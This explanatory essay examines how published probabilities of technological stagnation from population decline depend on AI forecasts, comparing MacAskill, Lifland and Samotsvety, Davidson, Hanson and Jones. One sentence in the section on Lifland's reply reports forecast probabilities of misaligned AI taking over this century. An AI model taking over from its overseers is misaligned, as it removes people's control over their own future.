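# How the probability of technological stagnation depends on AI forecasts

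## What stagnation means and why it depends on researchers

Technological stagnation is a long period in which technology, and with it income per person, almost stops growing in the most advanced countries. One reason to expect it is population decline. New technology depends on researchers. Birth rates in rich countries are now too low to keep the population from shrinking in the long run, and a smaller population will eventually mean fewer researchers. The open questions are whether progress would then stop and whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do enough of the researchers' work to keep it going.

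Near-zero growth differs from slow growth only in degree. If income per person grows 0.5 percent a year, it doubles in about 140 years, which is slow by modern standards but adds up. At 0.05 percent, doubling takes about 1,400 years, and growth has ended for most purposes. Stagnation means something like the second case, though authors draw the line in different places.

Stagnation differs from collapse in that a stagnant society keeps its hospitals and power grids and knows how to repair them. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example of a society losing technology in What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. The islanders gradually lost their complex tools, and by about 3,500 years ago they had stopped making bone tools. In the growth models that economists apply to a shrinking population, knowledge can stop growing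 but cannot shrink, so these models describe stagnation and are of little use for studying collapse.

### Why growth at the frontier needs new ideas

The frontier is the country, or group of countries, with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person. Economists usually use the United States to represent it. Income per person there has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold rise. Poorer countries can grow faster than that for a while by adopting what others have already invented, but frontier countries have nobody to copy.

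A frontier country also can't grow much by adding more of the machines it already has. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), explains why in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). If a fixed workforce keeps getting more equipment, eventually all the workers have as much as they can use, and another machine adds very little.

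Any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates the property by comparing computers with software. Giving a million workers computers to make them more productive requires building a million computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program needs to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, so each extra researcher can in principle raise everyone's income.

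Jones roughly estimates that new ideas account for about 1 percentage point of the 2 percent annual growth in America since the 1950s. Longer schooling contributed about 0.5 points and a larger share of the population in work another 0.2. Some 0.3 points came from putting people and resources to better use, largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Jones attributes two thirds of the point from ideas to a rising share of people doing research and one third to population growth. Jones admits that the split is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, but it suggests that much of past growth came from increases that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. That share is still very far from its limit of 100 percent, at one or two people in a thousand worldwide, so the number of researchers could keep rising for some time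 after the population begins to fall.

### The semi-endogenous growth law

Let A be the level of technology and R the research effort, meaning all the work that goes into finding new ideas. The growth rate of technology, g_A, is then

g_A = α R^λ A^(−β)

The constant α only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at that moment, and if λ is lower, growth less than doubles. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth a given team can produce to an eighth.

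Economists call a model with this equation semi-endogenous. Research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is usually set outside the model.

The long-run rate takes two steps to derive. For technology to grow steadily, the left side of the equation has to stay constant, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the second at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

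g_A = λ g_R / β

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 3, effort must grow 3 percent a year for technology to grow 1 percent. Steady progress, in other words, takes a research force that keeps expanding.

Evidence for a β that high comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares American productivity growth since the 1930s with the effective number of researchers, calculated from spending on research and other intellectual property. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 while productivity growth fell somewhat, so a unit of effort now yields about one forty-first of what it did. At that pace, the economy has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. The implied β is 3.4 for the whole economy, but for single technologies it ranges from 0.2 for the density of computer chips to about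 7 for one measure of corn yields.

These figures depend on what one counts. MacAskill's notes to What We Owe The Future include a recalculation by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who replaced productivity growth with growth of output per person since 1950 (about 2 percent a year). Comparing that with growth in research effort of about 4 percent gives a β of 2. MacAskill suspects this may be too low, since output per person also includes one-off gains unrelated to new technology. Doubling technology takes four times the research effort if β is 2, and eight times if β is 3. Bloom and colleagues also mention that part of the decline may have happened because established firms are spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. These points leave the size of β uncertain, but give much less reason to think it is zero.

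The table applies the law to three possible paths for research effort. In each case, λ is 1, β is 3 and technology initially grows 1 percent a year.

| Research effort | Growth of technology after 100 years | Growth of technology after 200 years | Level of technology after 200 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3 percent a year | 1 percent | 1 percent | about 7 |
| Stays constant | 0.25 percent | 0.14 percent | 1.9 |
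| Shrinks 1 percent a year | 0.13 percent | 0.04 percent | 1.5 |

With constant research effort, growth keeps slowing but never ends, and technology has no ceiling, whereas with shrinking effort technology levels off, in this example at about 1.6 times today's level. Living standards then level off too while the population dwindles away, which *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) calls the Empty Planet result, after a book on falling birth rates. Even with constant effort, though, growth of 0.14 percent is close enough to zero that many people would call it stagnation.

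Some economists prefer models in which β is zero, so a constant number of researchers can sustain steady growth forever. Davidson finds these models hard to believe because many of them need one parameter to have exactly the right value, and puts the chance that human population growth ultimately explains the steady income growth of modern times at about 75 percent. But income levels off in both kinds of model when Jones solves them for a population that falls 1 percent a year. It reaches 1.6 to 1.9 times its present level if ideas get harder to find, and about 2.7 times if they do not.

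### Why more output no longer produces more people

For most of history, higher output increased the number of potential inventors, because it meant more food, which let more people survive. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Population was what growth economists call an accumulable input, one that grows when output grows.

A loop like this should make growth speed up, and over the very long run it did. In the estimates Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are not much better than guesses, and many economic historians see a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than the long acceleration Davidson sees. The economist Michael Kremer found some independent support for the loop. Among five regions cut off from one another for thousands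 of years, those with more people in 10,000 BCE had more advanced technology in 1500. With only five cases, other explanations remain possible, such as Eurasia having better plants and animals to domesticate.

The loop broke in about 1880, when birth rates in the richer countries began to fall although incomes were rising, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output can still be used to build more machines, but since then it has made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous. That would explain why growth at the frontier stopped accelerating and settled at a steady 2 percent a year.

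In GovAI's webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, London School of Economics economist Rachael Ngai explained part of the reason birth rates have fallen. Children were useful on a family farm, and a woman could combine work with looking after them. City jobs took women out of the house, and they still do about three hours of housework and childcare for every hour that men do. Ngai doubted that childcare subsidies and maternity leave would be enough to reverse the decline.

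A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to stay the same size. According to United Nations figures for 2015 to 2020, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A small difference in the world average, just above or below the replacement level, determines whether the pool of possible researchers grows or shrinks. When research effort itself would start to decline is a separate question.

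Jones thinks better education is unlikely to make up for a lack of population growth for long. A smaller number of well-trained researchers could do the work of a larger one, but giving everyone 20 years of schooling would raise researchers' productivity only by a fixed amount. To replace population growth, their skill would have to keep compounding from one generation to the next.

### Where AI enters

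Nothing in the growth law requires R to be human. It can be the sum of two parts:

R = human effort + machine effort

where a unit of machine effort is whatever gets as much research done as one human researcher would. Jones made the same point in the GovAI webinar: people are a necessary input in the models that produce an empty planet, and AI might change that.

Suppose 100 people do all the research today and their number falls 1 percent a year. After 50 years, about 61 are left, so machines must do the work of the other 39 to hold research effort constant. Even then, technology growth would slow. To keep technology growing at 1 percent a year with β at 3, total effort must reach the equivalent of about 440 researchers. Machines must supply about 380 of that, more than six times what the remaining humans do.

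Until around 1880, people were accumulable, in the sense that more output led to more children, who grew up to find more ideas. Machines are accumulable too, so AI systems would restart this feedback loop if they can do research. More ideas would lead to more output, which would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas.

The simple sum can overstate what machines contribute because it treats human and machine effort as interchangeable. A few tasks that only people can do might hold up all the rest. There is also some historical reason for caution about how much automating research will raise growth. Over a century or more, microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have taken over parts of research, yet American growth has not sped up. Growth might have slowed without them, as Jones acknowledges.

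Research-replacing AI can do the work of human researchers widely and cheaply enough to make up for their falling number. Transformative AI, as Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra defined it, drives growth of world output to 20 or 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Explosive growth is Davidson's term for growth of world output above 30 percent a year, whatever the cause. AI that kept frontier incomes rising at 2 percent a year would prevent stagnation but fall far short of Cotra's threshold, so a forecast of transformative AI is only an indirect guide to when stagnation becomes avoidable.

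Timing is the other difficulty. Ngai asked in the webinar whether there would be enough time to build machines that could substitute for human brains before population growth ends. Ngai was doubtful, partly because the video-recognition systems of the day could hardly tell when somebody was drinking coffee. That evidence is long out of date, but the question still matters, and since nobody knows the answer, a forecast of stagnation has to include it as a probability.

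### Probabilities that depend on a condition

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. For example, a commuter's train is cancelled on 20 percent of mornings. The chance that the commuter is late for work is 90 percent given that the train is cancelled, and 5 percent given that it runs. If we don't know whether the train will run, we weight each of these chances by how often its case happens, so the overall chance of being late is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22 percent.

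The probability of stagnation depends on whether AI that can replace researchers arrives in time. Stagnation is presumably much less likely if it does. The overall probability combines both cases, weighted by how likely the AI is to arrive in time. A published probability could be this overall figure or the probability of stagnation if the AI doesn't arrive in time, so two people who agree about everything may give very different numbers. Such a number means little unless the reader knows which probability it is.

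## What published stagnation estimates assume about AI

The best-known probabilities of stagnation are overall probabilities. The forecasters have already assigned some probability to futures in which AI replaces human researchers, and the figure for stagnation comes out of the remainder. Other estimates apply only if AI does not replace human researchers, whose falling numbers are the starting point for most stagnation arguments. These include the economic models, which leave AI out, and a few forecasts with a caveat such as "unless AI comes first".

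Confusing an overall probability of stagnation with one conditional on AI not arriving leads to errors in calculations. Suppose a reader mistakes an overall probability of 35 percent for a conditional one and multiplies it by a two-in-three chance that AI doesn't arrive. The result, 23 percent, is too low because the 35 percent already accounted for the chance that AI arrives.

### MacAskill's four scenarios

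The debate about stagnation estimates started with an endnote to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill's 2022 book about the long-term future. MacAskill divides the world economy's possible futures up to 2100 into four scenarios.

| Scenario for this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, "tending towards stagnation" | 35 percent |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30 percent |
| Growth continues at 2 to 4 percent a year | 25 percent |
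| A global catastrophe kills billions | 10 percent |

The four probabilities add up to 100 percent, so the 35 percent is an overall probability that already accounts for the chance of faster growth. MacAskill isn't very confident in the figures. He first says only that each scenario has a probability between 10 and 50 percent, and warns that he will probably disagree with several of the numbers by the time the book comes out.

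The slow scenario is also broader than stagnation in the strict sense, because MacAskill defines it by the growth of total world output. Output has been growing by about 3 percent a year, and roughly 1 point of this comes from population growth. If the population stopped growing, output growth would fall to 2 percent, the bottom of the range for continued growth, even if incomes rose as fast as before. A slight decline in population would then move the world into the slow scenario. Some of the 35 percent may therefore cover futures in which frontier technology keeps advancing, but MacAskill does not say how much.

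In a note on how long stagnation might last, MacAskill writes that "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. If AGI excludes stagnation, his entire 35 percent chance of stagnation must come from futures without AGI, so the chance of getting AGI this century can be at most 65 percent. The forecasts he relied on allowed for a chance that low. They put the probability of AGI, or something close to it, by 2100 at anywhere from 5 to 90 percent, and he concluded that they fell far short of making it a near certainty.

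### Lifland's reply

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, responded in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022) that 35 percent was far too high and gave 5 percent instead. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that picks its members mainly for their track records, gave estimates ranging from 1 to 10 percent, which also combined to 5 percent. Lifland was one of the five, so this is only partly independent support. Forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do as well on a question about 2100.

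AI is the main reason for the low figure. Lifland gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, and Samotsvety's combined forecast was 81 percent. If transformative AI prevents stagnation, Lifland's estimate leaves at most a 20 percent chance of stagnation. He was also more pessimistic than MacAskill about misaligned AI, putting the chance of it taking over this century at 35 percent, against MacAskill's 3 percent.

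MacAskill replied that he was too busy to engage fully with Lifland's criticism, so he did not defend the 35 percent estimate in the exchange.

### Working out what each expects without AI

An author's overall probability of stagnation depends partly on how likely they think AI is to arrive. If AI rules out stagnation, dividing that overall probability by the author's probability that AI does not arrive gives their probability of stagnation in a world without AI.

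Lifland did this for both sets of numbers. MacAskill had not stated a probability for transformative AI, so Lifland inferred one by adding the 30 percent for faster growth to the 3 percent for AI takeover. That makes 33 percent, which leaves 67 percent for futures without transformative AI:

35 / 67 = 52 percent

Lifland's own numbers give a figure half as large:

5 / 20 = 25 percent

So the two also disagree about what would happen without AI. Their estimates of 35 and 5 percent differ sevenfold because they differ roughly 3.4-fold on whether AI arrives and twofold on what happens if it does not, and these differences multiply. Lifland attributes about half of his skepticism to AI timelines, though that skepticism also includes a disagreement about how long stagnation would last.

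The 52 percent needs some adjustment. If the 3 percent for AI takeover belongs to the catastrophe scenario, the remaining 67 percent consists of 35 for slowing growth, 25 for continued growth and 7 for catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. A world recovering from the death of billions tells us little about whether research runs out of people. Using only the growth scenarios gives

35 / (35 + 25) = 58 percent

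This is also the fairer comparison with Lifland's 25 percent, because his 80 percent for transformative AI sets catastrophe aside as well.

Even the 58 percent figure assumes that none of the 25 points MacAskill gave to continued growth depend on AI. Yet AI could take over a good deal of research and still only keep world growth at its usual 2 to 4 percent, which MacAskill would have counted as continued growth. If 10 of the 25 points were for such futures, only 15 would remain for continued growth without such AI, and the chance of stagnation would be 35 / 50, or 70 percent. The 58 percent could also be too high, since MacAskill says only that AI would "perhaps" be what speeds growth up. If 5 of the 30 points for faster growth had some other cause, the chance of stagnation would be 35 / 65, or 54 percent. It seems safe to say that MacAskill thought stagnation more likely than not in a world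 where AI never replaces researchers, but not how much more likely.

The Samotsvety range is even harder to interpret. If all five forecasters accepted the group's 81 percent for transformative AI, their probabilities of stagnation without it would range from 1/19 to 10/19, or 5 to 53 percent. The most pessimistic forecaster might then agree almost exactly with MacAskill about a world without transformative AI. But the five probably differed about AI too, and if so, we can't tell from their stagnation figures alone what they disagreed about.

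### Lifland's reasons for the lower figure

Lifland argues in part that AI is not the only way to get more or better researchers. He mentions human cloning and genetic enhancement, which he thinks are already feasible or nearly so, and are held back mainly by taboos. He expects at least some countries to try them if stagnation began to look likely, because success would give a country a chance of becoming a world power.

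MacAskill accepts that human cloning is technically possible. His notes to What We Owe The Future quote Mu-Ming Poo, one of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys, as saying that there is no technical barrier to it. The two disagree about whether anyone would do it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, MacAskill pointed out that humanity could have cloned people for quite some time and has decided not to. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins, there was an international outcry and he went to prison. MacAskill thinks this happens because the elites who run different countries tend to make similar choices, even without a world government.

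This is a reasonable but not decisive objection to the idea that some country is bound to break ranks. Lifland predicts what governments would do if they faced a permanent end to growth, and none has faced one yet. Timing seems a bigger problem, because a cloned or genetically enhanced child needs about 25 years to become a researcher. A country would have to begin decades before it needed the results, probably while growth was slowing too gradually to cause alarm.

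His other main argument is that research productivity may have fallen less than MacAskill thinks. In his notes, MacAskill gives a rough estimate that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800. Leopold Aschenbrenner calculated this in two ways. Research spending may have grown 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 4 percent in the twentieth, which compounds to about a thousandfold. Alternatively, the population able to contribute to frontier research grew about 15-fold and the share of people doing research grew about 30-fold, which multiplies to 450-fold. Economic growth at the frontier stayed roughly steady over that time, so a unit of research effort would now produce about one five-hundredth of the growth it once did.

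Lifland accepts the estimate of effort but doubts that growth stayed steady. Many of the most talented people now work on software, and much of what they produce is free to use and barely appears in economic statistics. He guesses that many highly productive people would rather lose half their salary than the internet. Research may also take a long time to affect output, as he thinks was happening with AI in 2022. Lifland finds it plausible that the true growth rate has risen 5-fold to 50-fold since 1800. In that case, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 instead of 500.

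This claim is hard to believe if it is about living standards. Productivity in England grew about 1.7 percent a year between 1810 and 1870. Five times that rate would be 8.5 percent, which would double living standards every eight or nine years, and fifty times would be 85 percent. Free search engines are valuable, but not enough to account for growth that fast. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to knowledge that has not yet reached the economy, but Lifland says he is particularly unsure about the delay.

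MacAskill had also anticipated the point about measurement. Unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if statistics omit more of them now than they used to, and he thinks they omitted more before 1970. The telephone, radio, television, electric light and running water improved life much more than measured output shows. Lifland wasn't convinced, because he thinks the internet has helped research more than the telephone did.

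Lifland also argues that new fields bring new easy discoveries. For example, soon after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers found that such models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. The argument is a good reason not to judge all of science by a mature field such as particle physics. It is a weaker objection to estimates for the whole economy, which already include any new fields that opened during the period.

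In earlier drafts, Lifland thought research productivity might not have fallen at all, and his probability of stagnation was a tenth of MacAskill's. After discussing the evidence, he accepted that it had fallen and disputed only by how much. A smaller decline would make growth slow more gradually, but growth would still eventually end if research effort kept shrinking. His doubts about measurement are therefore mainly a reason to expect stagnation after 2100 rather than before, which matters for a forecast that ends in that year.

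### Davidson's 25 percent for slow growth

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of a longer study, Davidson (2021) gives a probability of at least 25 percent that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing about 1.4 percent a year. It now doubles every 20 to 30 years.

Davidson attaches no condition about AI to the 25 percent figure, which appears alongside a probability of at least 10 percent for explosive growth. The 10 percent is roughly the product of a chance above 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough and a chance above one third that it then causes explosive growth. So both figures are overall probabilities, except that they assume civilization does not collapse. Davidson stated this assumption in reply to a reader of the forum version of the summary (2021) who asked about the growth probabilities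 in the full study. Those probabilities do allow for AI changing society in some unexpected way that prevents growth.

Lifland's method of division would not work well here, because part of the 25 percent could belong to futures that have human-level AI. Davidson leaves a chance of up to two thirds that growth does not become explosive even if such AI arrives, and growth might be slow in some of those futures.

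The 25 percent includes near-zero growth, but it also includes futures that nobody would describe as stagnant, so it is not a 25 percent chance of stagnation. If world output grows by 1.4 percent a year and the population is constant, average income doubles in 50 years. If the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the same growth in output raises income per person by 1.9 percent a year, almost exactly the historical rate at the frontier. In the full study, Davidson does call stagnation "a highly plausible scenario", but without putting a number on it.

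### Conditional forecasts and models without AI

The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to pause once the world's population and economy shrink, unless AI able to take over from people arrives first. This explicit condition is easily lost when others repeat the forecast. For instance, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Hanson as arguing that "Population decline implies innovation decline", which sounds unconditional by itself. Hanson's forecast describes what happens if AI doesn't arrive in time, so it doesn't help estimate whether AI will.

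In Jones's model, living standards level off while the population dwindles. The model has no explicit assumption about AI, but all its researchers are human, which has the same effect as assuming that machines never do a significant share of research. Jones thinks AI might change the result. The model also doesn't give a probability of stagnation, because it shows what happens if the population shrinks without estimating how likely that is.

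Economists still publish models of this kind. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) makes population growth the fundamental driver of long-run growth. The strength of the effect depends on how the economy divides its resources and how productive research is. In some cases, the model allows technological progress to make up for a declining population.

Most long-range growth projections leave out stagnation as well as AI. Davidson reviewed papers that extrapolate world output to 2100, including those used for climate forecasts, and found that most assume technology will advance at a constant rate. If such a projection shows 2 percent growth in 2100, that growth follows from the assumption and is not evidence against stagnation.

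Surveys of experts can also leave AI out, though less obviously. Davidson describes one in which economists and other experts forecast growth of world output per person up to 2100. Their average answer was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and their answers fitted a normal distribution well. That distribution implies about a 7 percent chance that growth averages less than 0.5 percent a year. The organizers showed participants growth rates from the twentieth century and did not mention AI, so we can't tell what, if anything, each expert assumed about AI replacing researchers. The 7 percent is also not directly comparable with the other figures, because growth could average well above 0.5 percent over the century and still be close to zero by the end.

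| Source | Threshold | Probability | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What We Owe The Future | World growth below 2 to 4 percent, "tending towards stagnation" | 35 percent | Already included |
| Lifland and Samotsvety | Same scenario | 5 percent | Already included |
| Davidson | World growth of about 1.4 percent by 2100 | At least 25 percent | Already included |
| Hanson | Innovation pauses | None given here | Explicit exception if AI comes first |
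| Jones | Income per person levels off | None | Left out |
| Expert survey | World growth per person averages below 0.5 percent | About 7 percent (calculated from the average and spread) | Not mentioned to participants |

### How MacAskill's view of AI changed

By 2025 MacAskill had shortened his AI timelines, telling 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view and now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In 2017 he had put more trust in the steady trends of the past century. Since then he had informally compared trend-based forecasts with forecasts based on detailed reasoning about how a particular thing works, and found that the detailed forecasts had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. There was also better evidence about AI, including models' fairly good results on tests of machine-learning research. He acknowledged that superforecasters,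 people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his new views.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, considers AI likely to match human research labor within two decades, meaning that AI systems could together do almost all the thinking that research requires. The paper uses the same semi-endogenous growth law as the argument for stagnation but reaches the opposite conclusion, because research effort grows much faster when AI does most of it. Human research effort grows by at most about 4 percent a year, while AI's would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends at the time continued.

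This is very hard to reconcile with a 35 percent chance of stagnation. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that AGI would rule stagnation out. If that is right, and "likely" means a probability above 65 percent, then all futures without AGI, including those in which growth continues, have a combined probability of less than 35 percent.

MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours two ways the acceleration might come later than he expected. AI capable of doing all of a scientist's work might be a long way off, or societies might hold it back through many small restrictions rather than a single ban, as they have with human cloning. The second possibility is a problem for the claim that a world with AGI would not stagnate, because a world could know how to build such AI and choose not to use it. MacAskill thinks such restraint would probably only delay the acceleration, because the technology would keep getting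 cheaper and more widely available, and the pressure to use it would grow.

MacAskill's forecasts have not become more cautious since. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he expected AI's role to grow until "essentially the whole economy is automated". In an undated forum comment posted as wdmacaskill, he wrote "I expect massive acceleration", although his best guess was that automating AI research would at first have a fairly modest effect, producing three to five years of AI progress in a single year.

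Neither MacAskill nor Lifland seems to have published a new probability of stagnation in 2025 or 2026, so their 2022 estimates of 35 and 5 percent are still in use, even though the AI forecasts behind at least the first are out of date. MacAskill's view of a world without AI has changed much less. In the 2025 interview, he still said that without AI he did not expect the technological advances of the next hundred years to be as impressive as those of the last hundred.

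## When human research effort would start to shrink

AI can prevent stagnation only if it takes over research before the shortage of researchers has brought growth close to zero. That deadline depends on when human research effort peaks and how quickly growth fades afterwards.

### When the population peaks

In its latest official projection, the United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Earlier editions projected a later peak or none. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and further growth after that, according to the chart site Voronoi. The UN now sees an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier (*World Population Prospects 2024*).

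In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect population to peak much earlier and lower, at about 9 billion around 2056. They think world fertility has probably just fallen below replacement, which the UN does not expect for another two decades. The global replacement level is about 2.2 children per woman, slightly above the usual 2.1, because more people in poor countries die young. Even below that level, population keeps growing for a few decades because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are still having children.

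Recent birth data support the lower projection. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that births in 37 countries were 9.3 percent below the UN's projection, though these countries may not be typical. The decline is also no longer confined to rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and found that country-specific trends now drive fertility down. Of these trends, 219 point downward and none is leveling off.

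They expect at most a small rebound in fertility. They guess that it will settle at about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe, with perhaps 1.8 in very religious societies. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and they see no economic force that would push fertility back to 2.1. But they admit that nobody has seen rates this low before and that they do not know whether fertility will recover. A population peak before the 2080s seems likely to me only because the UN has repeatedly had to move its projected date earlier. A peak in 2056 would require fertility to stay low almost everywhere.

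### Why researchers may peak earlier or later

The number of researchers could start falling before the population does. Researchers are adults of working age, and in an aging population that group shrinks while the total is still growing. The number of researchers also depends on where people live. China does a great deal of research, and the UN projects that its population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100, an average of about 1 percent a year, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). Much of the remaining population growth will be in Africa, where few people currently have the chance to do frontier research.

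The peak could also come later, because many people who could do research never get the chance. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from becoming inventors. Removing such obstacles would raise the share of people in research. If the population falls 1 percent a year, doubling that share over about 70 years would keep the number of researchers constant.

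Keeping technological growth steady is harder. With β at 3, research effort must grow 3 percent a year for technology to grow 1 percent, so if the population shrinks 1 percent a year, the share of people doing research must rise about 4 percent a year. Starting from 0.15 percent of the world's people, that share would reach 10 percent after roughly 105 years. Long before then, new recruits would probably have little talent for research. Wider access could delay the peak in research effort by decades, but it cannot replace population growth forever.

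### Hanson's estimate of the innovation left

In the Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Robin Hanson estimates how much more innovation to expect before a pause. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, so the total innovation over any period is proportional to the world's total economic output over that period.

In his simplified future, the economy doubles every D years until it suddenly starts to halve every H years. A shrinking economy produces a finite amount even over an infinite future, so the remaining innovation is finite too. Hanson asks how many more years of ordinary growth, T, would have produced the same amount. If the economy has size 1 at the switch, its total output is

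with continued growth for T years: D(2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2

with decline forever: H / ln 2

Setting the two equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore

T = D log2(1 + H/D)

Hanson puts the switch 30 years away and uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980. For H, he uses the population's halving time, which can be calculated from the fertility rate by assuming that a generation lasts 30 years.

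| Children per woman | Halving time (H) | Innovation after the switch (T) | Total, including the 30 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

The 1.68 looks like an error, because with replacement at 2.1, as in the other two rows, a halving time of 120 years corresponds to about 1.77 children per woman. The fertility rates that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect in East Asia, Latin America and northern Europe imply halving times of roughly 28 to 62 years, so their forecasts fit the upper two rows better.

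These figures are in years' worth of innovation at the old pace, which takes much longer in calendar time. With H at 60, the world would have seen only about 54 of its 73 years' worth of innovation after 73 calendar years. The rest would arrive slowly over the following centuries.

Hanson's assumption that innovation follows the size of the economy is the weakest part of his calculation. He defends it by saying that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. But Jones attributes most of the recent growth from new ideas to a rising share of people in research, so innovation has not simply followed the size of the economy. If that share kept rising, more innovation would remain than Hanson calculates. On the other hand, Hanson acknowledges that his sudden switch from growth to decline makes the estimate too high, because a gradual slowdown before the peak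 would leave less total output. He concludes that the world should expect no more than a century's worth of further innovation, and maybe only half a century's.

### Jones's Empty Planet result in numbers

Jones works with the number of people instead of the size of the economy, and calculates where income per person levels off. Let g be the initial growth rate of income per person and η (eta) the rate at which the population shrinks. In the older kind of model, where β is zero and ideas do not get harder to find, growth falls in proportion to the population. Final income relative to today's is

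y*/y0 = exp(g/η)

If income initially grows 2 percent a year and the population shrinks 1 percent a year, g/η is 2 and income ends at e², or 7.4 times its present level.

In the semi-endogenous model, the formula becomes

y*/y0 = (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

Here γ (gamma) is λσ/β, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly technology raises income. Jones sets β to 3 and γ to 1/3, which corresponds to λ and σ both being 1. The formula then gives (1 + 6)^(1/3), or about 1.9 times today's income. Starting from 1 percent growth instead of 2 lowers the result to 1.6 times today's income, or to 2.7 times in the older model. Doubling initial growth therefore raises income much more if ideas stay equally easy to find than if they get harder to find, when the gain is small.

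Jones's equations also give the path to these levels.

| Years of population decline | Growth, semi-endogenous | Income (start = 1) | Growth, older model | Income (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 percent | 1 | 2 percent | 1 |
| 50 | 0.36 percent | 1.5 | 1.2 percent | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.15 percent | 1.7 | 0.74 percent | 3.5 |
| 200 | 0.04 percent | 1.8 | 0.27 percent | 5.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 7.4 |

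In the semi-endogenous model, most of the early slowdown would happen even if the number of researchers stopped growing but didn't shrink. After 50 years of constant research effort, growth would fall to 0.5 percent, not much above the 0.36 percent with a shrinking population. The years to stagnation should therefore be counted from when research effort stops growing, although growth begins to weaken even earlier, as soon as effort grows more slowly than before.

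A country could try to avoid stagnation by raising its birth rate, but Jones finds that it may have only a limited time to do so. Parents in his model have children out of love and don't consider the ideas those children might contribute, so a government that did would want more births. But as knowledge accumulates and the population shrinks, each additional person adds less to the existing stock of knowledge, which weakens the case for more births. In Jones's calibration, once technology grows by less than about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet. This result depends on how his model values future people, and a government with other goals could still choose more births.

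### What could offset the decline

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against Hanson and Jones in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. They compared countries' birth rates between 1950 and 2020 with the growth of output per working-age adult 20 years later, when the children would be entering the workforce. Lower birth rates went with faster growth, and total output did not suffer. Wages also rose faster in American local labor markets with lower birth rates. The economists found more patents for labor-saving technology where birth rates were lower, and they suggest that firms develop it in response to a scarcity of young workers.

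The study is good evidence that a country can prosper with fewer young workers, but much weaker evidence about a world with fewer researchers. A country with few births can adopt ideas from everywhere else, and worldwide research effort was growing throughout the period. Comparisons between countries therefore cannot show what happens when the worldwide supply of new ideas dwindles. The study does suggest that a shrinking workforce would strengthen the incentive to automate, which could include automating research.

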